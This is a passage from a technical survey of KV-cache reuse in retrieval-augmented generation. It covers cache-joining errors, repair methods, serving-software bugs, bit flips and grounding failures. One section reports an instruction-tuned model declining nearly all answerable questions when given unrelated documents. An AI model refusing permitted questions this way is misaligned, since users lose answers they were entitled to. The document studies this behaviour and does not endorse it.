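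The safe method is prefix caching, which reuses a cache only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one. Later tokens don't affect earlier keys and values, so the result is the same as with a fresh cache. However, the retriever returns documents in changing combinations, so often only the system prompt and the first document match. *RedKnot* (2026) replayed 2,417 MuSiQue questions and found that, on average, about 95% of a passage's repeat uses followed different text.

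Full reuse avoids this restriction. The operator computes each document's cache once, processing each document separately, and the software joins the stored caches in whatever order the documents appear. As *KV-Repurpose* (2026) points out, one stored copy can then serve every prompt, whereas prefix caching may need a separate copy for each preceding context.

Reusing caches saves time only when the prompt is long enough. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *KVFocus*, found that the threshold was about 800 to 1,500 tokens. Sanovar and Taneja (2026), in *SIFT*, put it at 52,000 tokens for caches stored on disk in one of Nvidia's recent servers, because processors have sped up much more than disks. A system that retrieves five 100-word passages would save no time.

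### Three errors in a joined cache

Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position. Documents processed separately all start at the same position, so a joined cache contains several tokens at position 1 and none at the later positions. The software can correct this by rotating each stored key to its new position. Values need no correction because the model does not rotate them.

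Models also give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens mean. A joined cache has one set of sinks per document instead of the single set in a normal prompt, a pattern the model was not trained on. *CacheClip* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2025) puts the same system prompt before every document when computing its cache, then keeps only one copy of that prompt when joining the caches.

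The remaining error is harder to correct. Tokens in a later document never attended to the earlier ones. Suppose the prompt contains two documents and a question:

- Document 1: "Norvik makes pumps."
- Document 2: "In 2024 the company recalled 3,000 units."
- Question: "Who recalled 3,000 units in 2024?"

If the model reads the documents together, "company" in document 2 can attend to "Norvik" in document 1, and its keys and values in higher layers then contain information about Norvik. If the model reads document 2 alone, "company" cannot attend to document 1, so its keys and values are the same whether document 1 names Norvik or a competitor.

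The model may still answer correctly, because the question's tokens attend to both documents and can connect them. But if a third document names another pump maker, the stored numbers for document 2 don't link the recall to either company. The model may then name the wrong company, even though every word in the prompt is correct.

### Measuring the deviation

The deviation of a cached token in a given layer is the difference between its stored key or value and the one the model would compute from the full prompt. For values, its size is

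‖v_full − v_cached‖.

*CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) measures deviation as the absolute difference, while other researchers square the difference. Once the positions are right, the deviation in the first layer is zero. The first attention operation then introduces an error, which appears in the second layer's keys and values.

Zhang and colleagues derive this first error exactly for one attention head. If a token would have given a share α of its attention to the missing text, the error in the output is

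α(m − s),

where m is the attention-weighted average of the values in the missing text and s is the same average for the text the token could see. Suppose "company" would have given 60% of its attention to document 1, and take values with a single component, averaging 1.0 in the missing text and 0.2 in the visible text. The correct output is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The cached run produces 0.2, so the error is 0.48. There is no error if the token would have ignored the missing text, or if both averages are the same.

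Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheRepair* that the error in Qwen2.5-3B's keys was 31% of the size of the correct keys in the first eight tokens of each later chunk of text, and 18% in the rest. Models still answer many questions from joined caches, even though random noise of 10% destroyed a smaller Qwen model's recall in experiments by Deng and colleagues. The size of the error is therefore again a poor guide to the harm.

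### What full reuse costs

CacheRepair also compared joined caches with full prefill on 500 questions from each of four datasets, after correcting the positions. Each cell gives the F1 score with joined caches, then with full prefill.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.7 / 79.9 | 73.5 / 80.5 | 77.4 / 83.7 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 51.5 / 54.3 | 45.3 / 68.3 | 67.5 / 73.1 |
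| HotpotQA | 36.6 / 56.6 | 43.9 / 68.0 | 38.8 / 73.3 |
| MuSiQue | 14.6 / 31.6 | 20.5 / 39.5 | 17.6 / 45.0 |

The models lost 8% to 11% of their score on TriviaQA, where questions usually need only one document, compared with 35% to 47% on HotpotQA and 48% to 61% on MuSiQue. When one passage contains the whole answer, its separate cache already includes the attention between the words that matter. A good TriviaQA score therefore cannot show whether a model can still connect information across documents. It may not even show that the model can find a fact in a joined cache, since models can answer many trivia questions from their weights.

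MultiHop-RAG questions are meant to require several documents, but the two Qwen models lost only 5% and 8% on them. A dataset with "multi-hop" in its name may therefore not test the links between documents.

Better models can lose more performance when caches are joined. With full prefill, Qwen2.5-14B was 13 points ahead of Qwen2.5-3B on MuSiQue, but with joined caches it was only 3 points ahead. Performance can also fall as the number of joins increases. When Wang and colleagues divided the same text into 16 chunks instead of 8, the F1 score with joined caches fell from 23.1 to 16.5.

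*SAFE-KV* (Zhang, 2026) isolated the effect of the missing attention by giving every document the correct positions and the same instructions in front. With reused caches, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as with full prefill on only 47.2% of 500 HotpotQA questions and 37.8% of 500 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Both datasets require several documents per question. About nine in ten of the changed answers failed to match the reference. Not all of these were new mistakes, since the model had also answered many questions wrongly with full prefill, and even a change in wording counted as a changed answer. In a separate test with the evidence in a single document, reuse preserved every answer with up to four documents in the prompt but not with sixteen.

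### Recomputing the tokens that deviate most

Most repairs start from CacheBlend, which Yao and colleagues introduced. The model first processes all the tokens through an early layer and compares the results with the stored cache. It then picks the tokens that deviate most, typically fewer than 15%, and recomputes only those in the later layers, where they can attend to the earlier documents. All other tokens keep their old keys and values. In the example, the method would ideally recompute "company" and reuse the cache for most of document 2.

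CacheBlend relies on the assumption that most tokens attend little to other documents. In tests with three models, its F1 scores on question answering were 0.1 to 0.2 higher than those of full reuse, and Yao and colleagues reported no loss of quality compared with full prefill.

Later tests of CacheBlend were less favourable. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-14B, Wang and colleagues measured 73.3 with full prefill and 38.8 with full reuse. CacheBlend scored 46.1 at the largest setting that took no more than half as long as full prefill. It reached 68.6 when it recomputed 60% of the tokens, but it then took about as long as full prefill. Sanovar and Taneja report that CacheBlend reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 68% on a set of long-text tasks. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than that on every dataset in the table, even with no repair, so the tasks or the implementation must have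 differed a great deal. Researchers proposing rival methods ran all these tests, but they all found that recomputing a small share of the tokens often leaves a large loss.

One reason is that CacheBlend tends to recompute tokens at the start of each chunk and in later chunks, according to the Fusion RAG Cache paper. Those tokens lack the most context, but they are not necessarily the ones that matter for the question.

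Partial repair can also damage a fact that the cache held correctly. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the document contained the number 5663623, which the model had stored as several tokens. CacheBlend recomputed only some of those tokens, and the model answered 566362. A reader would have no reason to suspect this answer without checking the document.

### Choosing tokens by their effect on the answer

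KVFocus, from November 2026, also takes the question into account. When a later token attends to a cached token with weight a, a deviation of length d in the cached value changes the output by a × d, as long as the attention weights stay fixed. A token with a deviation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.02, while one with a deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.1. CacheBlend would recompute the first token, and KVFocus would recompute the second.

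The model processes the whole prompt through its first two layers. The software then multiplies each cached token's value deviation by the average attention the token receives from the last five tokens of the prompt. The tokens with the highest products go through the remaining layers, and the others keep their stored numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, four of which require several documents. KVFocus retained 82% of the average F1 score of full prefill when it recomputed 1% of the cached tokens, and 93% when it recomputed 20%. CacheBlend retained 71% and 76% at the same rates. The table shows F1 scores for finding a fact hidden in a long text, with 10% of the tokens recomputed.

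| Model | Full reuse | CacheBlend | KVFocus | Full prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.4 | 19.5 | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1 | 51.2 | 93.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 83.3 |

For two of the models, CacheBlend produced worse answers than no repair. The test requires finding one fact, so it overstates KVFocus's benefit. On HotpotQA, the same amount of recomputation raised Mistral-7B's score only from 24.3 to 32.8.

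The evidence for multiplying the two quantities is also weak. Ranking tokens by attention alone did slightly better than ranking them by the product in all four comparisons. Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring the question's attention to each token.

Choosing better tokens to recompute has limited benefit. Even when the researchers ranked tokens using measurements from a complete prefill, which a real system would not have, recomputing 10% of the tokens recovered only 74% of the F1 score lost through full reuse. A token that the model does not recompute still lacks the context of the other documents.

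### Links made before the question arrives

CacheClip uses a second, much smaller model to choose which tokens to recompute. The small model processes each document with the question, and CacheClip selects the tokens that receive the most attention in that model's last layer. To avoid recomputing only part of a number, it divides the text into groups of eight tokens and recomputes the selected tokens in a group only if there are enough of them.

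Yang and colleagues tested CacheClip with Qwen2.5-14B and a helper model with 135 million parameters. It retained up to 94.8% of the full-prefill score on tests of finding facts in long texts, and up to 85.0% on question answering over long texts. On HotpotQA it scored 51.3, compared with 44.1 for CacheBlend and 45.3 for APE, which corrects the repeated attention sinks but recomputes nothing.

FusionRAG does part of the repair in advance. For each document, it finds the ten most similar documents in the collection and recomputes the document's cache with those ten placed before it. When a question arrives, the model processes the question alone, uses the resulting query vectors to score the cached tokens, and recomputes the top 15%. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.2 with full reuse, 82.2 with only the recomputation at question time, almost 87 with both steps, and 86.9 with full prefill.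 On three datasets that require several documents, FusionRAG recovered between 56% and 100% of the lost F1 score across five models.

The advance step could weaken grounding. Document 1 may well be among the ten documents most similar to document 2, in which case the cache would link "the company" to Norvik before a question arrives. But the ten could also include a report on another pump maker that the retriever does not return for this question. The cache would then contain information from a document outside the prompt, and the model might name a company that no retrieved passage mentions.

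### Predicting the correction

CacheRepair, from September 2026, corrects the joined cache with a separate network of 9 to 159 million parameters, so the main model recomputes nothing. The network receives the cache in compressed form, together with the text's tokens. Its attention passes information in both directions within a document and from earlier documents to later ones. For every token, the network predicts the difference between the stored keys and values and the correct ones, and the software adds this difference to the cache.

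Wang and colleagues ran the main model on the same texts separately and together, and trained the network to predict the difference between the two caches. Each main model needs its own network, which doesn't receive the question as input. The table shows each model's F1 score with its largest network, and the difference from full prefill in points.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
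|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9 (−2.9) | 82.3 (+1.8) | 82.2 (−1.5) |
| MultiHop-RAG | 53.6 (−0.7) | 65.3 (−3.0) | 72.7 (−0.4) |
| HotpotQA | 55.4 (−1.3) | 61.2 (−6.8) | 64.9 (−8.4) |
| MuSiQue | 26.3 (−5.3) | 35.2 (−4.3) | 37.8 (−7.2) |

On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the repair recovered 69% to 94% of what full reuse had lost, and the first token of the answer arrived 1.7 to 3.5 times sooner than with full prefill. A smaller network for Qwen2.5-3B halved the error in the keys but cut the error in the values by only 18%. Correcting the keys may therefore matter more than correcting the values, as the noise experiments by Deng and colleagues suggest.

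A bad correction is much worse than none. When the researchers stopped the network from passing information between documents, the F1 score on MuSiQue fell to 1.3, compared with 14.6 for the unrepaired cache. Even the working network only estimates what the model would have computed. It could in principle attach the wrong name to "the company", and an F1 score would not distinguish the resulting wrong answer from any other.

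### How much repair is enough?

In SAFE-KV, Zhang used a stricter standard, checking whether the repaired cache gives the same answer as full prefill. Recomputing only one selected document raised agreement only from 35% to 38% on 100 questions, because every later document still has a cache computed without the selected one. If document 3 says "its director resigned", repairing document 2 does not update document 3's cache with whose director it was.

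SAFE-KV recomputes everything from a selected document onwards. This restored the same answer for 100.0% of the HotpotQA questions and 98.4% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. However, it recomputed 95% and 93% of the context, respectively, and full prefill was the better choice in every speed test. The prompts also placed the supporting documents first and marked them with high retrieval scores. Without those cues, the same method preserved about 91% of the answers while recomputing 76% to 80% of the context.

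The amount of repair needed also varies by question. In *CACHESMITH*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) increased the share of the cache that CacheBlend recomputed until the model answered correctly. Some questions needed almost no recomputation, while others needed more than 80%. With 20 passages, recomputing 35% was enough for nine questions in ten, but with 40 passages it took 65%. When the share was fixed at 15%, accuracy fell from 65% with 10 passages to 39% with 40. An operator who sets one share for all questions will therefore leave some caches badly damaged and won't be able to tell which ones.

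### Did anyone measure faithfulness?

Nearly all of these results come from comparing answers with a reference or with the answer from full prefill. Zhang and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, but it saw only the question, the reference and the prediction, so it judged whether the answer was correct, not whether the documents supported it. None of these tests changed a document to see whether the answer would change too, so they don't measure how much the answers rely on the documents.

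The exception is the FusionRAG study, in which Wang and colleagues scored whether answers were faithful to the retrieved text. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models and recomputed 15% of the tokens. Qwen3-32B's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Questions | CacheBlend | FusionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| MuSiQue | 0.52 | 0.55 |
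| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The researchers conclude that FusionRAG does not cause hallucinations, but they give no faithfulness scores for full reuse or full prefill. Without those scores for comparison, a faithfulness score of 0.55 on MuSiQue could mean that joining the caches greatly reduced faithfulness, or that the model would have scored 0.55 anyway.

The scores show that F1 is a poor substitute for faithfulness. On HotpotQA, CacheBlend recovered only 6% of the F1 score that Qwen3-32B had lost through full reuse, while FusionRAG recovered at least 56%. Yet their faithfulness scores differed by only 0.03. An answer that gives a fact about the wrong company, for instance, would be incorrect but could still be faithful to the retrieved documents.

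Separately computed document caches lack attention between documents, and compressing them would also introduce rounding errors. Asad and colleagues measured faithfulness with rounded caches but deliberately avoided joining separate ones. Nobody appears to have measured the combined effect of the missing attention and the rounding errors.

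## Do software bugs and hardware faults corrupt stored evidence in practice?

Software bugs have corrupted the caches of live services. In September 2026 Cloudflare, which runs open-weight models for its customers, fixed a fault that had put text from some customers' requests into answers to other customers. Memory faults can also change cached evidence, but what is known about their effect on answers comes from experiments. Nobody appears to have measured how often either problem corrupts a RAG system's answers.

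### How requests share a cache

A server that answers many users at once reserves one large area of graphics memory for all their KV caches. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, divide this area into small pieces. In vLLM, each piece is called a block and normally holds the keys and values of 16 tokens. For every request, vLLM keeps a block table, which lists the blocks that hold each part of the prompt. It also counts how many requests are using each block, and when the count reaches zero, it can give the block to another request.

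For prefix caching, the software points the block tables of several requests to the same blocks. To find blocks that a new prompt can reuse, vLLM computes a hash, a short code, from each block's tokens and the previous block's hash.

The hash identifies the text that a block is supposed to represent. It doesn't depend on the stored keys and values, so it still matches after something has overwritten them.

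### Three ways to get the wrong block

In November 2026, Cheong and colleagues described 29 past cache-management bugs they had found in the change histories of vLLM (7 bugs) and SGLang (22). Their checker, KVGuard, records which requests may read or write each cache block and which entries the software has filled. It detected all 29 bugs and found 8 new ones, 3 in vLLM and 5 in SGLang. Most of the 37 arise when several optimizations run together, such as predicting several tokens ahead while moving caches between machines.

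In one vLLM bug, the scheduler moved a request's write position back into a block shared with other requests. Suppose many users ask about the Sydney Opera House, and their prompts share the blocks for passages A and B. One user's next token could then overwrite the keys and values for "Copenhagen". Everyone who later asks about these passages would get the damaged block. The log would still show "Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen", but the model might answer "Sydney" or reply that the passages don't give a birthplace.

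A bug in SGLang freed blocks too early. When a request finished, the software kept its opening text available for reuse but also marked the same block as free. Another customer's request could then fill the block with part of a contract, for example. The next request about the opera house would match the stored text of the passages but receive the contract's keys and values. The answer might contain the other customer's data or name a city from the contract.

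In the third example, the software never filled a block. To save graphics memory, an operator can move cached passages to the computer's main memory and load them back later. Because of a bug, vLLM loaded only the more recent blocks that a request needed but marked the older ones as loaded too. In the opera house example, passage B could come back intact while the block for passage A still held data from the previous request. The model would then have Utzon's birthplace but might not connect him with the building. Since the leftover data changes, the same question could get different answers on different days. The software might also share the unfilled block with later requests.

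Cheong and colleagues did not test RAG, so these are illustrations. For each past bug, they ran both the faulty version of the software and the corrected one. A vLLM bug that let unused rows of a batch write into other requests' blocks changed 30 of 64 outputs. An SGLang bug changed 8 of 8 outputs in one run and 6 of 8 in another. However, most of the past bugs produced no visible symptom, and two of the new ones currently have no effect because later steps happen to ignore the bad entries.

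We can't read the 30 out of 64 as a rate for ordinary use because the researchers chose requests that would trigger the bug. They also counted all changed outputs, which were not necessarily wrong.

Bugs in serving software can cause wrong answers. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sends a server many overlapping requests and looks for unexpected behaviour. It found seven bugs in vLLM and SGLang that corrupted the server's stored state or let one request affect another, and the developers confirmed all seven. The researchers tested one such bug on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. Affected requests mostly returned fluent, well-structured answers that differed from the original ones, and some gave a wrong final number. The same problems gave stable answers when they ran alone or alongside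 an ordinary request.

When the researchers replaced the text of the request that triggered the bug with unrelated text, the corrupted answers did not change. A cache fault can therefore cause a wrong answer without inserting another user's words, so a search for leaked text would miss that kind of fault.

### What providers have reported

Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the prefill machines had room for only 681,280, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*. Cloudflare knew about the difference but expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. Instead, between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 responses to such prompts contained text from other customers. The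 software does not clear cache memory between requests, so old contents stay until new ones replace them.

According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, the model gave no error message, and an outside security researcher raised the alarm on 8 September. A RAG system that puts a whole archive into the prompt could have come near the limit of roughly half a million English words, but one that supplies a few passages would not have.

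The Chinese developer Zhipu AI found two cache faults in the service that runs its GLM-5 models, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's own account. Users had complained of garbled text, repetition and strange characters in coding tasks. Engineers reproduced these problems only when they simulated the heavy load of the live service, at a rate of 3 to 5 anomalies per 10,000 requests. In one fault, the server reused cache memory while data for an earlier request could still be arriving. In the other, the model could read cached data before it had finished loading.

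Providers sometimes blame the cache for a fault without explaining what went wrong. In the forum thread *Qwen3-32B starts hallucinating when CCU increases*, a customer of the provider Groq described a test with prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens. The output was normal with up to four simultaneous users, but with more than four, it contained strange tokens and lost its format. A reply in the thread attributes this to a problem with prefix caching that has since been fixed.

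Other cases of poor output did not involve corrupted evidence. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a caching change meant to remove old reasoning from a conversation once, after an idle hour. A bug made the removal repeat at every turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The reasoning was missing from the prompt itself, so the keys and values were correct for the text the model received. Anyone who compared the prompt with the full conversation could have found the missing reasoning.

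### How often do these faults spoil answers?

A bug's existence does not show how often it spoils answers, because the bug may need an unusual combination of settings, and even then the model may not need the damaged block. The provider reports contain only a few numbers. Cloudflare's 155 is a count of responses, which cannot be turned into a rate without the number of requests. Zhipu AI's rate of 3 to 5 per 10,000 was measured under simulated heavy load and covers only anomalies conspicuous enough for engineers to notice, so it does not measure fluent wrong answers.

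The most detailed published rates concern a different kind of fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers, along with two faults in how the system generated and chose tokens. The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. These figures measure misrouting, and many of the misrouted requests may still have received acceptable answers.

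The same report helps explain why better figures are scarce. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were noticing, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could inspect. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. A RAG provider looking for cache corruption would face all these difficulties and would also have to check answers against the retrieved documents.

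### A single flipped bit

Hardware can corrupt a block even when the software is correct. A memory cell may accidentally lose its charge, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and attackers can sometimes induce such errors. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits and find out what one error does to a shared block. This study was separate from their tests on trivia and multiple-choice questions.

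The experiments used Qwen3-8B and a system prompt of about 103 tokens, followed by varied user questions. Each trial flipped one bit of one cached value in the prompt's six shared blocks. Each 16-bit value has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its rough size, and seven fraction bits that set its exact value. The effect of a flip depends greatly on which bit it changes, as the example of 0.75 shows.

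| Bit flipped | 0.75 becomes | Requests whose output changed | Trials with incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.754 | 20% | 0 of 150 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 45% | 0 of 150 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 | 46% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ | 92% | 127 of 150 |

The output stayed fluent in practically every trial except at the three highest exponent bits. At the other 13 of the 16 positions, only one of 1,950 trials ended in incoherent or endlessly repeating text. In one fluent output, the model named "Oxygen" as an example where it had previously named "Helium".

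The outputs here ran to as many as 128 tokens, and in the pair's other tests most changes to longer answers did no harm.

In a further test on two models, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit in a block and then sent 100 more requests through it. Between 32% and 100% of those requests gave a changed output, depending on the bit and the model, and the share did not fall significantly over time. They did not follow any block beyond 100 requests. Nothing in normal operation rewrites a finished block, and the software keeps frequently used blocks in memory.

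Requests that began with other text gave exactly the same output as before. This makes the fault harder to notice, because an operator who tracks average quality sees mostly unaffected requests. Checks for repetition or improbable text would catch the incoherent outputs, but a fluent answer looks normal unless someone can compare it with an undamaged one. In RAG, comparing an answer with the retrieved documents could expose an unsupported claim, but it would not show that a correct answer came from the model's weights.

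Passages that only one request uses appear to be less exposed. In a preliminary test, bit flips in blocks shared between requests changed some output in about 64% of trials, compared with about 7% for other blocks. A popular document placed directly after the system prompt would be among the more exposed passages.

The study does not show how often such flips occur in working servers. Nobody had demonstrated a complete attack on a chosen shared block. The vLLM maintainers declined a protective patch in April 2026 because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

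### What protection costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Three or more flipped bits in a group can defeat it. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that many graphics cards with GDDR memory, a common type, have error correction switched off by default. Error correction also does not protect against software bugs, because the memory stores whatever the software writes, including the wrong user's data.

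A checksum can catch changes that error correction misses. Yamamoto and Matsuura's version computes a code from a block's keys and values when the block is complete, and again each time a request reuses it. If the codes differ, the software discards the block and recomputes it from the text. This caught all 120 flips in their test and raised no false alarms over 3,000 requests.

They measured no slowdown, but they ran one request at a time on a machine whose processor and graphics chip share memory. On most servers, the two have separate memories, and the software would first have to copy the blocks between them. Each block of Qwen3-8B takes up 2.25 mebibytes, so checking 5,000 shared tokens would mean copying about 700 mebibytes per request. The check can also miss a flip that happens after it runs but before the model reads the block. It also misses errors that were already in the block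 when the software computed the first code, because the codes will match.

An operator could instead recompute shared blocks at regular intervals. If the software replaced a block after every 1,000 uses, one flip could affect at most 1,000 answers. Recomputation adds prefill work even when nothing is wrong, and the operator still wouldn't know which earlier answers to distrust.

Cloudflare has built a check against mix-ups between requests, described in *Smaller, faster, safer*. Each piece of cache memory carries a tag that changes whenever the software reassigns it. The server records the tags expected for each request and stops the request if one doesn't match. In tests, the check lowered throughput by less than 1%. It is optional for each deployment, and it compares tags rather than contents, so it would miss a bit flip and, presumably, a block that belongs to the right request but was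 never filled.

KVGuard checks whether the software has filled an entry, but its designers intend it mainly for development. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it increased the time per generated token by an average of 3.0% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang. With a 1-billion-parameter model and prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, a typical length for RAG, generation took up to 7.6 times as long in vLLM and 10.8 times as long in SGLang. Nvidia's general memory checker was far slower in a comparison on short prompts, and it cannot detect that a request has read the wrong block because it treats the whole cache as one valid area. Cheong and colleagues suggest running KVGuard on a small sample of live traffic, where a single report would be enough to reveal a bug. KVGuard does not cover errors in the scaling factors that compressed caches need, or cases where two different texts produce the same hash.

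Zhipu AI instead monitors for symptoms of corruption. Its servers use a fast method to propose several tokens at a time, which the main model then accepts or rejects. The engineers found that the model accepted unusually few proposals when the cache was mismatched and unusually many when the model had begun to repeat itself. The system now stops a response in either case. The test for too few accepted tokens starts only after 128 tokens, so it would not check a one-line answer to a RAG question.

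## Why does grounding also fail when the stored evidence is intact?

A model can compute an exact cache from the right passages and still give an ungrounded answer. It may answer from its weights instead of the passages, or pick words from them that match the question only superficially. Recomputing the cache would not help in either case, because the new cache would be identical.

### Relevant documents that barely move the model

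Yeh and Li looked for the cause in the hidden state of the last prompt token, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. They tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions from each of four datasets. For each model, they called a question easy if the model could answer it without documents and hard if it could not. They compared the hidden states when the prompt contained a relevant document, a distracting one, a random one or no document.

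Random documents moved the state far from the no-document state, while relevant documents moved it only a little. One would expect the opposite, especially on a hard question. In Llama4-17B, the states with relevant documents were far from the no-document states in the earlier layers but drew close to them between layers 35 and 46. Yeh and Li conclude that the last layers increasingly favour parametric knowledge and weaken the influence of the evidence.

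This could explain why Gemma3-27B answered 27.8% of hard trivia questions wrongly even with a relevant document. Gemma had only 50 of these questions. The published percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers can't come from 50 or fewer answers, but they can come from 115. The researchers probably tried several documents on some questions, which would mean the answers were not independent.

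Adding three distracting documents to the prompt lowered Gemma's accuracy on these questions from 65.2% to 57.1%. Yeh and Li report that models did about as well with all 20 retrieved documents as with a relevant one alone, but Llama4-17B's accuracy on hard trivia questions fell from 62.8% to 43.8%.

### Does a small shift mean that the evidence went unused?

The states appear close together in a two-dimensional plot that Yeh and Li made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The plot shows only the first two directions. Random documents often led the models to refuse, so much of the variation was probably between answering and refusing. A change from "Aarhus" to "Copenhagen" could be small by comparison and barely visible in the plot.

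Their follow-up test found a difference that the plot doesn't show. They kept 16 dimensions and trained a linear probe, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The probe distinguished states with a relevant document from states without one with high accuracy, though the states were closer to the boundary than in the comparison with random documents (an average distance of 0.31 instead of 0.78 for Gemma on trivia questions).

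The answers are stronger evidence that the models used the documents. Gemma missed every hard question without a document, but answered 65.2% correctly with a relevant document and 0.7% with a distracting one. The relevant documents must have determined most of those correct answers, even though the final states hardly changed.

The last prompt token also determines only the start of the answer. If the answer begins with "Jørn Utzon was born in", the first word may be equally likely with and without the passages. The model attends to the cached passages again when it generates the name of the city. The convergence in the last layers may therefore mean only that both prompts lead to the same first word. Yeh and Li acknowledge that a single token does not capture what happens during the response.

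### Refusing a question the model can answer

Unrelated documents caused a different failure. With a random document, Gemma declined 97.6% of the easy trivia questions, all of which it could answer without a document. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning declined only 3.8% of its easy questions and answered 89.4% correctly. The effect was weaker in the other two models, which still answered 34% to 39% of their easy trivia questions correctly.

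Whether these refusals are a fault depends on what the system is for. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines a faithful model as one that answers when the context contains enough evidence and abstains when it doesn't. By that definition, Gemma behaved almost perfectly. Yeh and Li would prefer a model that points out the missing evidence and still answers if it can. That behavior suits a general assistant better than a search tool for legal files.

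### When the weights override the passages

*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) provides older and more direct evidence that models can answer from their weights instead of a document. It introduced Fakepedia, a set of paragraphs that contradict facts the models had learned, such as one implying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The models then chose between the true answer and the paragraph's answer. The table shows how often they chose the paragraph's answer.

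| Model | No special instruction | Told to use only the context |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 92% |
| Llama2-7B | 1% | 22% |
| Llama2-70B | 73% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 28% |

The middle column partly measures whether a model accepts an absurd claim, and "Paris" is a reasonable answer if the model hasn't been told to use only the paragraph. The last column is better evidence of override, since GPT-4 Turbo still answered from its own knowledge in 72% of cases despite the instruction.

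These models are old, and override seems less common in some newer ones. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% when the researchers changed names in the passages to contradict what the model had learned. It fell almost as far, to 59%, when they left the facts unchanged and added irrelevant passages on similar subjects.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, tried to measure how often override happens with ordinary passages. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into facets, small questions about one fact each. Three models answered every facet from the passages alone, from the passages and their own knowledge, and without passages. The researchers counted evidence as overridden if the retriever had found relevant text and the model failed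 with the passages alone but succeeded in one of the other conditions.

By this measure, parametric knowledge overrode the evidence in 28.4% of medical facets and 42.3% of HotpotQA facets. The HotpotQA figures for the three models average 40.9%, so the published 42.3% may be wrong. The rates ranged from 12.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on medical facets to 47.1% for Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA.

However, the definition includes cases where there was nothing to override. In Elchafei and colleagues' own example, one facet asks which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl. The best passage was similar to the question, but no passage supported the answer "Billy Vessels". The model declined to answer when it had to use only the passages, as the instruction required, and named Vessels when it could use its own knowledge. They count this as override, although the passages may not have contained the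 answer.

The definition also leaves out the clearest cases, in which a model answers correctly from the passages alone but reverts to a wrong answer from its weights when it may use both. The scheme would classify the evidence in these cases as helpful, because the model fails without the passages and succeeds with them alone. The percentages therefore measure how often a model's own knowledge succeeded where the passages alone did not, which is often a good thing. On hard HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 0.41 from the passages alone, 0.43 from its own knowledge alone and 0.61 with both.

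The easiest remedy for override is to change the prompt. *SI-FACT* (2025) describes a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion ("Bob says ...") and asks what that person thinks. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that combines this with an instruction to rely on the context, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and questions to which the model's own answer was wrong. On HotpotQA, answers from the weights fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, but answers that matched the passage also fell, from 60.3% to 47.8%.

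### Matching the words and missing the question

A model can also rely on the passages too much. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama-3-8B-Instruct combined questions with passages. For each answer, the researchers built an attribution graph, in which the nodes are tokens and each arrow is weighted by how much one token contributed to another.

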